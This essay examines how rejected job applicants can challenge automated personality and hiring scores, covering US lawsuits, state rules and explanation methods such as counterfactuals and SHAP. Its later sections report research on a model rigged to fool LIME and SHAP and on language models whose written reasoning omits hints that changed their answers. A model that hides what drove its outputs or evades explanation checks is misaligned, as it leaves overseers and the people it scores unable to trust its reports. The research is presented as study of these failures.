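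Eightfold moved the case to federal court and asked the judge to dismiss it. In the motion, the company called itself a maker of software that employers build into their own systems for internal use, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). It added in July that it does not compile dossiers from outside sources or sell reports. MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026) quotes the company as writing that the FCRA is a lasting solution "just to a different problem".

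This defence is strongest if Eightfold processes only what applicants and employers give it. An employer that uses purchased software to sort its own applications is not obviously receiving a report from the software's maker. But the privacy policy, as the plaintiffs describe it, refers to professional data from LinkedIn, Stack Overflow and GitHub, which is hard to reconcile with the denial. The plaintiffs' wider allegations about location data and device activity are weaker because they are made "upon information and belief", without the plaintiffs having seen their files, though they are suing partly because nobody showed them those files.

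In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, took a view close to theirs. It advised that a company producing hiring scores could be a consumer reporting agency if it used data from sources other than the employer receiving the score. FindLaw reports that the Bureau withdrew the advice in May 2025. Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) points out that the withdrawal did not change the statute, which the court will have to interpret for itself.

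Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard the motion on 4 August 2026. She had not ruled when Epstein Becker Green wrote about the case around the start of September, and Mills (2026) still treated the question as open in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* on 1 October. A ruling against Eightfold at this stage would only let the case continue.

If the plaintiffs eventually win, someone in Kistler's position would learn of Eightfold's assessment before it happened and could refuse it, though an employer might then drop her application. She would get a copy of the report before PayPal rejected her, and she could find out where the data came from. If the file contained another Erin Kistler's GitHub profile, she could have it removed. Wilful violations also cost between $100 and $1,000 each under the FCRA, and the Californian statute sets a minimum of $10,000.

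She would still not learn why the model had scored her 2.5 and not 4. The FCRA does not require an agency to disclose its formula, its weights or the evidence that its scores predict good work. The section on access to files (15 U.S.C. § 1681g) also exempts "risk scores or predictors" from disclosure, so Eightfold might send her the data without the score. She would probably still see the score, because the employer must send her a copy of the report before rejecting her, and that duty has no such exception. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give rejected borrowers the specific reasons for the refusal, but no federal statute gives rejected job applicants the same right.

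### Baker v. CVS Health

Some laws ban a type of assessment altogether, so an applicant can object to it without showing that any particular score was wrong. Massachusetts prohibits employers from giving lie detector tests to applicants or staff. Verrill's *Compliance Check* explains that the definition covers written examinations as well as machines, if someone uses the results to detect deception or to give an opinion on a person's honesty.

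Brendan Baker applied for a supply chain job with the pharmacy chain CVS. The company allegedly had him record a video interview through the vendor HireVue, with questions about integrity, and used AI to assess the recording. Baker argued that this was a lie detector test. Massachusetts requires every job application to carry a printed notice that such tests are unlawful, and according to his *Second Amended Complaint*, the CVS application did not have one. The statute lets people sue and sets minimum damages of $500 per violation.

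On 30 October 2023, a federal judge refused CVS's request to end Baker's case early (Manganis, *CVS Can't Defeat Job Seeker's AI Lie Detector Claim*, 2023). In February 2024, Judge Patti Saris also refused to dismiss his claim about the missing notice. She reasoned that the notice would not have told Baker that the interview was a lie detector test, but "it would have primed him to view the interview more critically" (ArentFox Schiff, *Using New Technology to Vet Job Applicants*). She also rejected CVS's argument that individuals cannot sue over the notice. Baker could therefore pursue all his claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *CVS Can’t Trim Worker Suit Over AI Use Under Lie Detector Law* (2024).

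At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so Saris did not decide whether the interview was a lie detector test. No court seems to have decided it since. The ruling showed other applicants how to sue, and by May 2025 Morgan Lewis' *Class Action Litigation Over Massachusetts Lie Detector Statute Surges* (2025) described a growing number of class actions. An employer can avoid the notice claim by adding two sentences to its application form, without changing how it scores applicants. The ban itself would be a more serious obstacle, but perhaps only for vendors that say they measure honesty.

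### State and city rules

Several states and New York City have written rules specifically for automated hiring decisions. The table compares what they give an individual applicant.

| Rule | Notice | Reasons | Correction | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, from January 2027 | Before use | On request, how the tool processed the person's data to produce its output | Inaccurate personal data | Often optional in hiring |
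| Colorado, from January 2027 | When the person encounters the tool | A plain description of the tool's role, within 30 days of an adverse decision | Factually incorrect data | On request |
| Illinois, since January 2026 | That the employer is using AI | None | None | None |
| New York City, since July 2023 | 10 business days before use | None, but the notice lists the characteristics assessed | None | None |

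California comes closest to the European right. Its privacy agency's regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in hiring and other significant decisions. Applicants can ask for the tool's logic in enough detail to understand how it produced its output about them, although the business may withhold trade secrets. They can also opt out, but an employer may refuse if it uses the tool only to assess how well people would do the job and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. This exception is unusual because it requires the tool to be valid, but the employer makes the first judgment about whether its own tool works.

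California's rules do not apply if a person involved in the decision knows how to interpret the output, considers it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the result. An employer whose recruiters meet these conditions does not have to explain the score under these rules.

Colorado's law is wider because it applies when a tool "materially influences" a decision, so it can cover a score that a recruiter reads alongside a CV (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). The Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), lists a right to "meaningful human review and reconsideration" after an adverse decision. Unlike the GDPR's right to human intervention, this right could apply even if a recruiter was genuinely involved from the start.

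However, the explanation that Colorado requires may contain little detail. An employer could describe the tool's "role" by stating only that it used a personality score to rank applicants. Applicants have a right to correct factual errors in the data the tool used, such as a wrong date of employment, but probably not the trait it inferred. An applicant in Colorado may therefore get a reconsideration without knowing what to object to. In California, applicants may learn how the software reached a score but not get anyone to reconsider it.

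Colorado's attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to settle what the description must contain. A lawsuit by the AI company xAI could also delay the law. xAI sued over the version that Colorado repealed in May 2026, but Epstein Becker Green reports that the company can ask for an injunction within 28 days of the final rules. Neither Colorado's law nor California's regulations give applicants a new right to sue, so applicants would depend on the state to act. Until 2030, Colorado's attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation, if it can be fixed, before going to court.

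Illinois offers much less. Since January 2026 its Human Rights Act has required employers to tell people when they use AI in hiring and several other employment decisions. In May the state's human rights department proposed detailed rules that would have required employers to name the product, its developer and the categories of data it collects. The department withdrew them on 2 June and has not published a replacement. An older Illinois statute on video interviews goes a little further. Before using AI to analyse a recorded interview, an employer must explain how the AI works and what general types of characteristics it uses, and must get the applicant's consent. The applicant receives this global explanation before there is any result to contest.

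New York City's Local Law 144 relies mainly on audits. An employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups, or how highly it scores them. The law does not require auditors to compare people with and without disabilities, so a tool that screened out people with bipolar disorder could pass the audit. Applicants can ask for a different selection process, but the employer can refuse.

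The city's consumer protection department has enforced even these modest duties poorly. Mills reports that in a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the department's approach "ineffective" because of misrouted complaints and superficial reviews. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 line about hiring tools never reached the department. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one that appeared to be breaking the law, but the auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. Mills writes that the department has since begun its own investigations and issued its first fines, but does not name a company that has paid one.

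## How explanations of a personality score are produced

European law and California's regulations require companies to explain how software produced a person's score, but let the companies choose the method. A developer can summarise the whole model in a few rules, look for changes to the person's data that would have altered the result, or divide the score among the pieces of data that went into it. Recently, developers have also begun asking language models to write reasons for the scores they give.

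Ramon and colleagues applied the first two methods to the same model in 2021, and describe themselves as the first to use either method in psychological profiling. Their data came from 6,408 users of an American non-profit's money-saving app who had linked their bank accounts and completed an optional 30-statement Big Five questionnaire. The researchers turned each person's 2019 transactions into 578 features. For each of 285 spending categories, they calculated the share of the person's transactions and the share of the money spent. The other eight features described spending as a whole, such as the average size of a transaction.

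For each trait, the researchers labelled roughly the top third of questionnaire scores "high". They then trained a random forest, a model that averages the outputs of many decision trees, to predict who was in that group. Both kinds of explanation describe the forest's prediction, whether or not it was right.

### Rules for the whole model

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone spent more than a certain share of their money on subscriptions. People can easily read one small tree but not a forest of them, so rule extraction uses a surrogate model, which is a simple model fitted to imitate the complex one.

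Ramon and colleagues first recorded which people the forest classed as highly neurotic, then fitted a single new tree to those classifications, using the same 578 features. The fitting algorithm finds the question that best separates the people classed as highly neurotic from everyone else, divides people by their answers, and repeats the search within each group. The researchers did not use the questionnaire scores at this stage, because the new tree is supposed to reproduce the forest's output, including its mistakes. They allowed at most three questions in a row, so each path through the tree became a rule with up to three conditions.

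Under the first rule for neuroticism, the model predicts high neuroticism if a person put no more than 0.3% of their money through Square Cash (an app for sending money to friends and family), spent no more than $57.08 on an average transaction, and made no more than 0.7% of their purchases in clothing and accessories. A second rule predicts high neuroticism for people who put a larger share of their money through Square Cash, if they spent over 0.5% of their money on subscriptions and no more than 3.9% on loans and mortgages. The rules classify nobody else as highly neurotic.

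The researchers measured how well the rules matched the forest using fidelity, the share of people for whom the two produced the same result. They tested this on people whose data had not been used to fit the rules. Fidelity for high neuroticism was 79.0%, compared with 58.2% for a random explanation. Across the five traits, it ranged from 72.1% for openness to 81.6% for agreeableness.

These percentages are less impressive than they sound. The published figures imply that the forest classed about 298 of every 1,000 people as highly neurotic. The rules picked out about 261, of whom about 175 were among the forest's 298. They missed the other 123, or about four in ten (recall, the share they found, was 58.6%). A rule that classed nobody as highly neurotic would have agreed with the forest about the remaining 702 people, a fidelity of 70.2%. The published rules improve on this baseline by nine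 percentage points for neuroticism, and on the equivalent baseline for openness by less than four.

An applicant who received the neuroticism rules could compare them with her bank statements. If she were one of the 123, she would find that neither rule fitted her, although the model had classed her as neurotic. For extraversion and conscientiousness, the rules missed more than half of the people the model had classed as high. As Ramon and colleagues point out, even an applicant who did fit a rule could not rely on it to work out what would have changed her result. If she had bought more clothes, the first rule would no longer have applied, but the forest might still have classed her as neurotic because of another combination of spending that the rules leave out.

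The rules are more useful to someone who has to judge the model as a whole. A psychologist might be reassured that frequent purchases in discount stores count towards conscientiousness, which fits the trait's association with self-control. She might worry that Square Cash appears in the rules for all five traits, because an app that only certain kinds of people use can be a good predictor for a while but may stop distinguishing between people once everybody has it. Square Cash would also stand out in the researchers' ranked lists of the most important features, but such lists do not show whether using the app more makes a person look more or less neurotic, or how its effect depends on other spending.

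### What would have changed one person's result

A counterfactual explanation starts from one person's data. Ramon and colleagues used a search procedure that works roughly as follows:

1. Take the person's score and the cut-off above which the model classes someone as highly neurotic.
2. Replace one feature with its median, the middle value among the people in the training data, and compute the score again. Do this for each feature in turn.
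3. Keep the replacement that lowers the score most.
4. If the score is still above the cut-off, add further replacements, trying the most effective ones first, until the class changes.

The replaced features make up the explanation. For example, the person the paper calls Person d had a neuroticism score of 0.65, one of the highest in the sample. Two replacements were enough to change the class. Person d would not have been classed as neurotic with fewer purchases in the category "Shops" and less money spent on subscriptions. Both changes were decreases because the median was below Person d's own figure in each case. Another person, with a score of 0.69, needed five replacements, two of which were increases (clothing purchases and restaurant visits). The model can therefore class someone as neurotic partly because they rarely buy something.

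Person d would learn which two habits mattered, but not how much less spending would have been enough. The software inserted the median, so it has a figure for this, but the published explanations omit it. "Shops" is also hard to interpret, because the 285 categories also include department stores, discount stores and supermarkets.

Most of the features are shares of a person's total spending, so if the share spent on subscriptions falls, another share must rise. The search changes one share without adjusting the others, so strictly speaking it produces a spending pattern that nobody could have.

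If a developer replaces a feature with its average or most common value instead of its median, the explanation for the same person might change. Ramon and colleagues think developers should always state which replacement they used.

The explanations used an average of 0.3% of the 578 features, or about two. They also varied widely, and 91.1% of those for neuroticism were unique. Two women in the sample fitted the first neuroticism rule, but one's explanation involved petrol stations, Square Cash and taxis, while the other's involved her average transaction, clothing, fast food and public transport. The researchers suggest that a company worried about applicants gaming its system may prefer individual explanations to general rules, because one person's explanation is of little use to anyone else.

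The 91.1% figure understates how much the people with the highest scores had in common. The paper prints explanations for eight of them, and "Shops" appears in all eight, but neither of the two neuroticism rules includes it. Someone who saw only the rules would miss a category that helped decide each of these cases.

Ramon and colleagues also compared people whom the model had rightly and wrongly classed as neurotic, based on their questionnaire results. Those wrongly classed needed fewer changes to escape the label, an average of 1.79 features against 2.09. This makes sense because higher scores generally took more changes to bring below the cut-off, and a mistaken classification is more likely to be borderline. But the averages differ by only about 0.3 features, so person d, whose explanation had two features, could not tell from that number whether the model had classed them correctly.

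### Dividing a score among its features

Counterfactuals explain why someone ended up in one class rather than another. Feature attribution explains the score itself by giving each feature a number for how much it raised or lowered the score. The two dominant feature attribution methods are LIME and SHAP.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many slightly altered copies of a person's data and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving more influence to the copies that most resemble the original data. The weights in that sum are the explanation. The sum is another surrogate model, but it only has to imitate the complex model on data similar to that person's.

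SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, borrows from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley had worked out a way to share the winnings of a team among its members according to what each contributed. The difficulty is that a member's contribution can depend on who else is already there. Shapley's solution was to imagine the members joining one at a time, note how much each adds on arrival, and average this over every possible order. In SHAP the features are the members and the score is the winnings. The Shapley value of feature *i* is:

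$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *N* is the set of all *n* features, and *S* is any group of them that excludes *i*. *v(S)* is the model's score when the features in *S* have the person's real values and the rest have typical values. The bracket is how much adding feature *i* to *S* changes the score. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings of the features in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*.

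The calculation is easy with two features. Suppose a much simpler model used only purchases in shops and money spent on subscriptions, and gave these scores for one person:

| Real values used | Neuroticism score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.30 |
| Shops only | 0.45 |
| Subscriptions only | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.65 |

Adding shops first raises the score by 0.15, from 0.30 to 0.45. Adding it second raises the score by 0.25, from 0.40 to 0.65. The Shapley value of shops is the average of these two increases, 0.20. Subscriptions raises the score by 0.10 when added first and by 0.20 when added second, so its value is 0.15. The two values add up to 0.35, exactly the difference between this person's score of 0.65 and the starting score of 0.30. SHAP is attractive because its values account for the whole difference.

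The same table shows how attribution differs from a counterfactual. If the cut-off is 0.35, replacing either feature alone leaves the score above it, at 0.40 or 0.45, so the counterfactual has to include both. If the employer raises the cut-off to 0.50, replacing the shops feature alone lowers the score to 0.40 and changes the class, so the counterfactual contains only one feature. The Shapley values are still 0.20 and 0.15. A rejected applicant told only that the shops feature had added 0.20 would not know whether she would have passed without it.

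With 578 features, there are too many groups to try one by one, so software estimates the values from a sample of groups or uses shortcuts that work for particular kinds of model. Someone also has to decide how many features to show. Counterfactuals don't require this decision because the list ends once the class changes, which Ramon and colleagues consider an advantage.

An assessed person who receives a SHAP explanation usually sees a bar chart that ranks features by influence. Kandala, Moharir and Nayak (2025), in *From Explainability to Action*, argue that even a psychiatrist would get little from such a chart during a 15-minute consultation, because it is "just more data to interpret". They propose giving a language model the SHAP or LIME output, clinical guidelines and the patient's history, and having it write a short summary in ordinary language. They did not build or test this system,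 but they describe an earlier project in which a conventional model predicted suicide risk from clinical notes, SHAP identified the main risk and protective factors, and a language model turned these into a narrative that followed a standard clinical framework. The language model only words the explanation of a score that another model produced.

### Reasons written by language models

Many newer systems use language models to read an interview or a piece of writing, assign the scores and write the reasons for them. The simplest way to get a reason is to ask the model for one in its instructions. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026) had 33 people hold 20 short conversations with a chatbot about topics such as a recent mistake or a task they had to finish that week. A second language model then read all the transcripts and estimated the Big Five traits,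 with instructions to give a reason in two or three sentences. Participants later saw their scores on a chart with explanations of the traits.

Other developers also ask for evidence. In *LEX-EC* (2026), a language model had to label each trait low or high from a person's writing. In some versions it also had to fill in a "justification" field, and a prompt included instructions to give direct quotes and to do its best if the evidence was insufficient. A student whose short introduction revealed little could therefore still receive a label accompanied by a quotation.

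The quotations in an explanation of a personality score may have played no part in producing the score. *Ask, Answer, and Detect* (2025) describes a system that predicts a person's Myers-Briggs type from social media posts by way of questionnaire items. To explain one prediction, the researchers removed items and measured how much the prediction changed, which identified the influential ones. They then had a different model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, search the person's posts for passages that matched those items. GPT-4o selected these quotations after the prediction had been made, but a reader who saw only the finished table could easily think they had caused it.

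In video job interviews, a model can cite the applicant's face and voice as well as their answers. Hu, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *EMMR*, built a two-stage system that scores traits from HEXACO, a six-trait alternative to the Big Five. In the first stage, one model describes the applicant's facial expressions and another describes tone of voice and rhythm of speech. Each also names an emotion and the behaviour that suggested it, such as raised eyebrows. A third model removes duplicates and vague statements like "might be nervous". In the second stage, a model receives the answers and these descriptions, identifies the trait each question was meant to bring out, and gives a score from 1 to 5 with a justification based on what the applicant said and did.

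An applicant might then read that she scored low on extraversion partly because she sounded sad. She could dispute this, and she might well be right. When Hu and colleagues looked into erratic extraversion scores, they found that the audio model had labelled 30% of voices sad and 14% contemptuous, although most of the candidates were neutral. It had apparently misclassified slow or low-pitched speech as negative emotion. Errors in the extraversion scores were more than twice as large for voices labelled sad as for neutral ones (a mean squared error of 0.66 against 0.29). Hu and colleagues tested the scores but not the justifications, so it is unknown how often the justifications repeated the mistaken emotion. The AI Act's ban on inferring emotions would probably rule out using the system on real applicants in the EU.

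Systems for detecting depression keep the most detailed records. *HiMA-MDD* (Chen and Peng, 2026) uses a recorded clinical interview to fill in the PHQ-8, a questionnaire that scores eight symptoms of depression from 0 to 3. It first divides the interview into exchanges, each a question and its answer. One language model matches the exchanges to symptoms. Four others, each responsible for a group of symptoms, propose scores and cite the exchanges they relied on. Another checks the results for unsupported scores or contradictions and can send them back once for revision. A total of 10 or more across the eight final scores counts as a positive screen.

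The software saves every step. It gave one participant the maximum of 3 for depressed mood and cited two answers, including one in which the participant spoke of having hit "rock bottom". It gave the same participant 2 for feelings of failure and cited three passages about guilt, regret and family. Unlike a list of spending categories, this record would show patients which of their own words had counted towards each symptom, so they could object that a remark was a joke or referred to something years ago.

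However, the written record may explain a different score from the one the system reports. In the complete version of the system, a separate statistical model adjusts the eight scores after the language models have finished. It uses numerical summaries of their work, such as their confidence and how often they revised a score. The adjustment made the totals more accurate, but it does not change the written record. A patient could therefore read an argument for a score of 3 when the system had reported a 2, with no explanation of the change.

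In *EDA*, Fu, Shang and colleagues (2026) describe software that looks for nine signs that earlier studies had linked to depression, five in the voice and four in the face and head. Each has a measurable definition. For example, a long pause is a silence of at least half a second within an answer. The software records when each sign starts and stops, and a language model that can process audio and video checks the clip. The software then compares the person's overall pattern with those of people already labelled depressed or not depressed, and chooses the closer group.

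Language models also search the transcript for symptoms and reach their own verdict. If it differs from the verdict based on behaviour, a model rereads the transcript. Its new verdict is used only if it reports a confidence above 0.8. Otherwise, the behavioural verdict is used. In one published case, the transcript review noted that the person had lost interest only in a particular game, which is weak evidence of a general loss of interest. The model's confidence was 0.60, so the behavioural verdict stood. The same happened in the other two published cases. The transcript is the part of the record that is easiest for a person to understand and answer, but it did not settle the outcome in any of the three cases.

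Anyone can easily check a time-stamped record, such as one of someone looking down for two seconds, by watching the clip. Fu and colleagues found that the software's labels for these signs agreed with human judges 91% of the time. But this agreement only confirms that the person looked down. In one of their two collections of videos, the software recorded a lowered head for 93% of the people labelled depressed and 82% of the others. In the second collection, the figures were 21.8% and 22.0%, so the sign did not distinguish the groups. A patient would also need to see the comparison group to know what her lowered head had contributed.

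Some systems described as evidence-based give the assessed person no written explanation. Shan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Protocol Personality Assessment with LLMs*, describe their interview scoring as "evidence-grounded", but the evidence is a set of records of five other people whom human judges have already rated. Three language models receive these records as examples, compare the applicant with them and return only numbers, which the software averages. To explain such a score, an employer would have to ask the models for reasons afterwards or use the older methods to test which changes to the applicant's answers would have altered it.

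## Whether the explanation describes what the model did

An explanation is faithful if it describes what produced the output. An unfaithful one names something that had no influence or leaves out something that did. European law appears to require faithfulness, since the CJEU asked for the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data.

An explanation can be faithful, meaning that it describes what the model did, or plausible, meaning that it sounds right to the reader, without being both. A recruiter who reads that an applicant scored low on conscientiousness because she mentioned two missed deadlines will probably believe it, whether or not the deadlines affected the score.

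A surrogate model can have high fidelity, meaning that it reproduces a large share of the original model's outputs, without being faithful to how that model produced them. Suppose a retailer's model rates applicants as low in conscientiousness if they spend more than 2% of their money on subscriptions. A developer fits a surrogate that instead uses whether they spend more than 2% on taxis. If the same applicants exceed both thresholds, the surrogate reproduces every rating but uses the wrong rule to explain it.

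| Person | Subscriptions | Taxis | Model | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test person A | 4% | 5% | Low | Low |
| Test person B | 3% | 4% | Low | Low |
| Test person C | 1% | 0% | Not low | Not low |
| Test person D | 0% | 1% | Not low | Not low |
| Applicant | 4% | 5% | Low | Low |
| Applicant, corrected | 4% | 0% | Low | Not low |

The surrogate matches the model on all four test people, so its fidelity is 100%. The retailer tells the applicant that taxi rides lowered her rating. She proves that the rides were her brother's and has them removed, but the model still rates her low because it does not use taxi rides. Testing the surrogate on more people would not expose the mistake as long as people who pay for subscriptions also take taxis. To find it, the developer would have to change one habit in the data, keep the other the same, and run the real model again.

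The same problem can arise without a surrogate. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares models that make the same predictions but rely on different features. So even knowing all of a model's outputs isn't enough to determine how it works.

### Explanations that disagree

Explanation methods that faithfully describe the same thing should agree with each other. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, first by interviewing 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 21 had often seen methods conflict over the same prediction. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against refusal in another.

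The researchers then trained models on the records of 4,937 criminal defendants, with seven features each, and 1,000 German loan applicants, with twenty. They explained individual predictions with LIME, a version of SHAP, and four methods based on gradients (how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly). For a neural network trained on the defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. Disagreement was stronger for the loan applicants, perhaps because their records had more features. It was stronger still for a model that sorted news articles by topic and treated each word as a feature. Among the 11 most important words, most pairs of methods put the same word in the same place less than 10% of the time.

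These results are a bad sign for explanations of a spending model with 578 features or a personality score based on an essay. But LIME and SHAP agreed closely on images, so the problem is less serious in some cases. Gradient methods also cannot be applied to an ordinary random forest like the one in the spending study.

Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to another 25 practitioners and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the answers, practitioners either chose by an arbitrary rule, such as favouring a particular method, or said in effect that they didn't know.

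Later papers have somewhat overstated these findings. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites the interviews as a large study in which 84% of users met conflicting explanations, but that figure represents 21 of 25 people. A benchmark that compared 17 explanation methods on 20 measures of quality supports the paper better. The measures conflicted, so a developer could not use them to pick the right method.

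*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) offers a partial answer, which is that many of these methods compute different quantities and there is no reason to expect them to match. A small example shows why. Suppose a neuroticism score rises by 0.05 for every percentage point of spending on subscriptions and by 0.02 for every point spent on taxis. A typical person spends 1% on each. Someone who spends 1% on subscriptions and 11% on taxis gets these explanations:

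| Method | Subscriptions | Taxis |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| SHAP | 0 | 0.20 |

Both rankings are correct: the gradient ranks subscriptions first because a change there would move the score fastest, and SHAP ranks taxis first because they most set this person apart from a typical one. The paper recommends treating a conflict between two methods as real only after checking that they explain the same output, use the same comparison point and have run for long enough.

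Even different versions of SHAP can give different explanations. *GRANITE* (2026) attributes the differences to features that act in combination and features that vary together. Spending data have the second problem, since someone who makes many subscription payments usually also spends more on subscriptions. Some versions give no credit to a feature the model ignores, while others may credit it because it varies with one the model uses. As a remedy, *GRANITE* divides people into groups within which the methods mostly agree.

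This answer seems right, and it rebuts the charge that attribution methods are mostly noise. It is less useful to an applicant, because she receives only one bar chart, chosen by the company, and cannot tell which question it answers.

### Explanations designed to mislead

A company could also design a model so that the explanation method gives a false reason for its decisions. Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues demonstrated this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). LIME and SHAP both run the model on altered copies of a person's data, many of which look unlike any real person's. The researchers trained a detector to recognise these copies. Their model used race or sex to make decisions about real people, but switched to an irrelevant feature when the detector flagged a copy. LIME and SHAP then tended to present the irrelevant feature as the reason for the model's decisions, although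 LIME was easier to fool.

Spending data would make this trick easier. If one share in a copy changes and the others don't, the shares no longer add up to 100%, so a dishonest vendor could spot the copy by checking the total and would hardly need a detector. The trick would be harder to use against an explanation method that adjusted the other shares to produce realistic copies.

Deliberate fraud of this kind is probably rare, and an inspector who could read the code might find it. Sebastian Bordt, Michèle Finck and colleagues made a broader objection in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022). They call a context adversarial when the person giving the explanation and the person receiving it have opposed interests, as an employer and a rejected applicant often do. The employer chooses the method, its settings and the comparison data. Different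 choices give different explanations, and nothing establishes any one of them as the true one, so the employer can pick the least awkward one without lying. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, also note that decision makers have little incentive to give people evidence against their own decisions.

The objection is strongest against attributions. It is weaker against counterfactuals, because anyone who can run the model can check a claim such as "with half as many taxi rides you would have passed", although the employer could still choose the most convenient of several true counterfactuals. The applicant cannot run the model, but a data protection authority or a court reviewing a claim of trade secrecy might. An official could also fix the method and the comparison data in advance, which would remove most of the employer's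 freedom to choose. Such checks are needed in practice, because CK, the woman refused a phone contract in Vienna, had been shown a favourable score that did not match her refusal.

### Whether written reasons mention the real cause

When a language model gives reasons for a personality score, it is generating more text, and nothing in how it works guarantees that this text describes how it reached the score. Researchers usually test this by asking a question with and without a hint, picking out the cases where the hint changed the answer, and checking whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint.

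Miles Turpin and colleagues ran an early test of whether models' explanations mention what influenced their answers in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one condition, they arranged the example questions in the prompt so that the right answer was always (A). The models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, then picked (A) more often on new questions, even when it was wrong. The researchers read 426 explanations supporting these wrong answers, and only one mentioned the pattern. The rest gave plausible arguments for the wrong option.

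Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, describe what they did more accurately, but not reliably. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using a hint in about 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%.

Training that rewards only the final answer may be part of the cause. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), models learned arithmetic from problems that came with a hint. Under ordinary reward training, they followed wrong hints increasingly often but seldom mentioned the hint in their written working. Four changes to the training method made them mention it much more often. Their answers also came to depend more on the written working, so the models had not merely learned to add a remark about the hint.

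*CRoS* (2026) proposes another training method. In one of its examples, all seven versions of a model changed a correct answer of 1 to the hinted answer of 0. The version trained with CRoS also gave the wrong answer, but its explanation was more explicit about the hint's influence. This would be real progress for a person being assessed. If software lowered an applicant's score because of a recruiter's note in her file, she would want the explanation to mention the note, even if her score stayed the same.

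Readers can't tell from a model's written reasoning alone whether its answer depended on that reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured how many reasoning steps mattered to a model's answer, with and without a cue suggesting a particular answer. With the cue, 58 of 100 answers changed to the suggested one, 37 already matched it and five still differed from it. The cue sharply reduced the number of steps that mattered, even in the 37 cases where the answer stayed the same. In those cases, comparing the two answers would not have revealed that the model was relying much less on its written reasoning.

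*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) found something similar by comparing texts. When a model gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions, its two pieces of reasoning were 96% as similar as when its answers matched. Only GPT-4o's reasoning changed significantly along with its answer. A similarity score could miss one decisive sentence, so this evidence is weaker than a test that measures the effect of each step.

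The results are more encouraging for hints that take effort to use. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) repeated an earlier experiment on eleven models. Some prompts contained the planted answer, while others contained a calculation that led to it. It found that a model's reasoning remains informative when the model has to do the calculation, because it needs to write out the steps to reach the answer. The experiment used only questions that each model could already answer correctly, since a model that is stuck may follow a hint for lack of a better option.

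Personality scoring probably gets little of this protection. A model may need to write out its steps to solve a long sum, but it can rate someone as disagreeable without doing so. The protection may also be shrinking. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

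Most of these experiments used questions with a known right answer, which a personality assessment does not have. But a vendor could run the same test on its own product by changing only the name or the gendered words in an interview transcript. If the extraversion score changed and the written explanation still mentioned only the applicant's hobbies, the explanation would be unfaithful.

### Reading the model's internal activity

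Researchers can instead ignore what the model writes and examine its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. For years their main aim was to describe how every component of a model contributes to its answers, but two leading groups have moved away from this. Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it was changing direction (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*), and Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic a year later. Anthropic's team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months, such as catching bad behaviour that a model's written reasoning does not reveal.

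Nobody seems to have traced a Big Five score through a model in this way. The closest work concerns what chatbots infer about their users' age, sex or education. In 2024, researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict such attributes from the activations of Llama-2-Chat. The probes were right 94% to 98% of the time, which looked like good evidence that the model represents such attributes of its user.

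*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) tested whether the user's attributes could be predicted from the text of the conversations alone. A classifier that saw only short sequences of words or characters, with no access to the model's internals, scored 92% to 98%. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal the attribute, so the probes were almost certain to succeed. Garg concludes that the original results neither establish nor rule out that the model has an internal picture of the user. An employer's auditor would face the same difficulty, because any classifier could predict an applicant's extraversion if she kept mentioning parties.

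Asking the model directly is no substitute. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026), a model called Kimi was asked to guess users' characteristics from their conversations. Except for gender and English proficiency, it did no better than always guessing the most common group.

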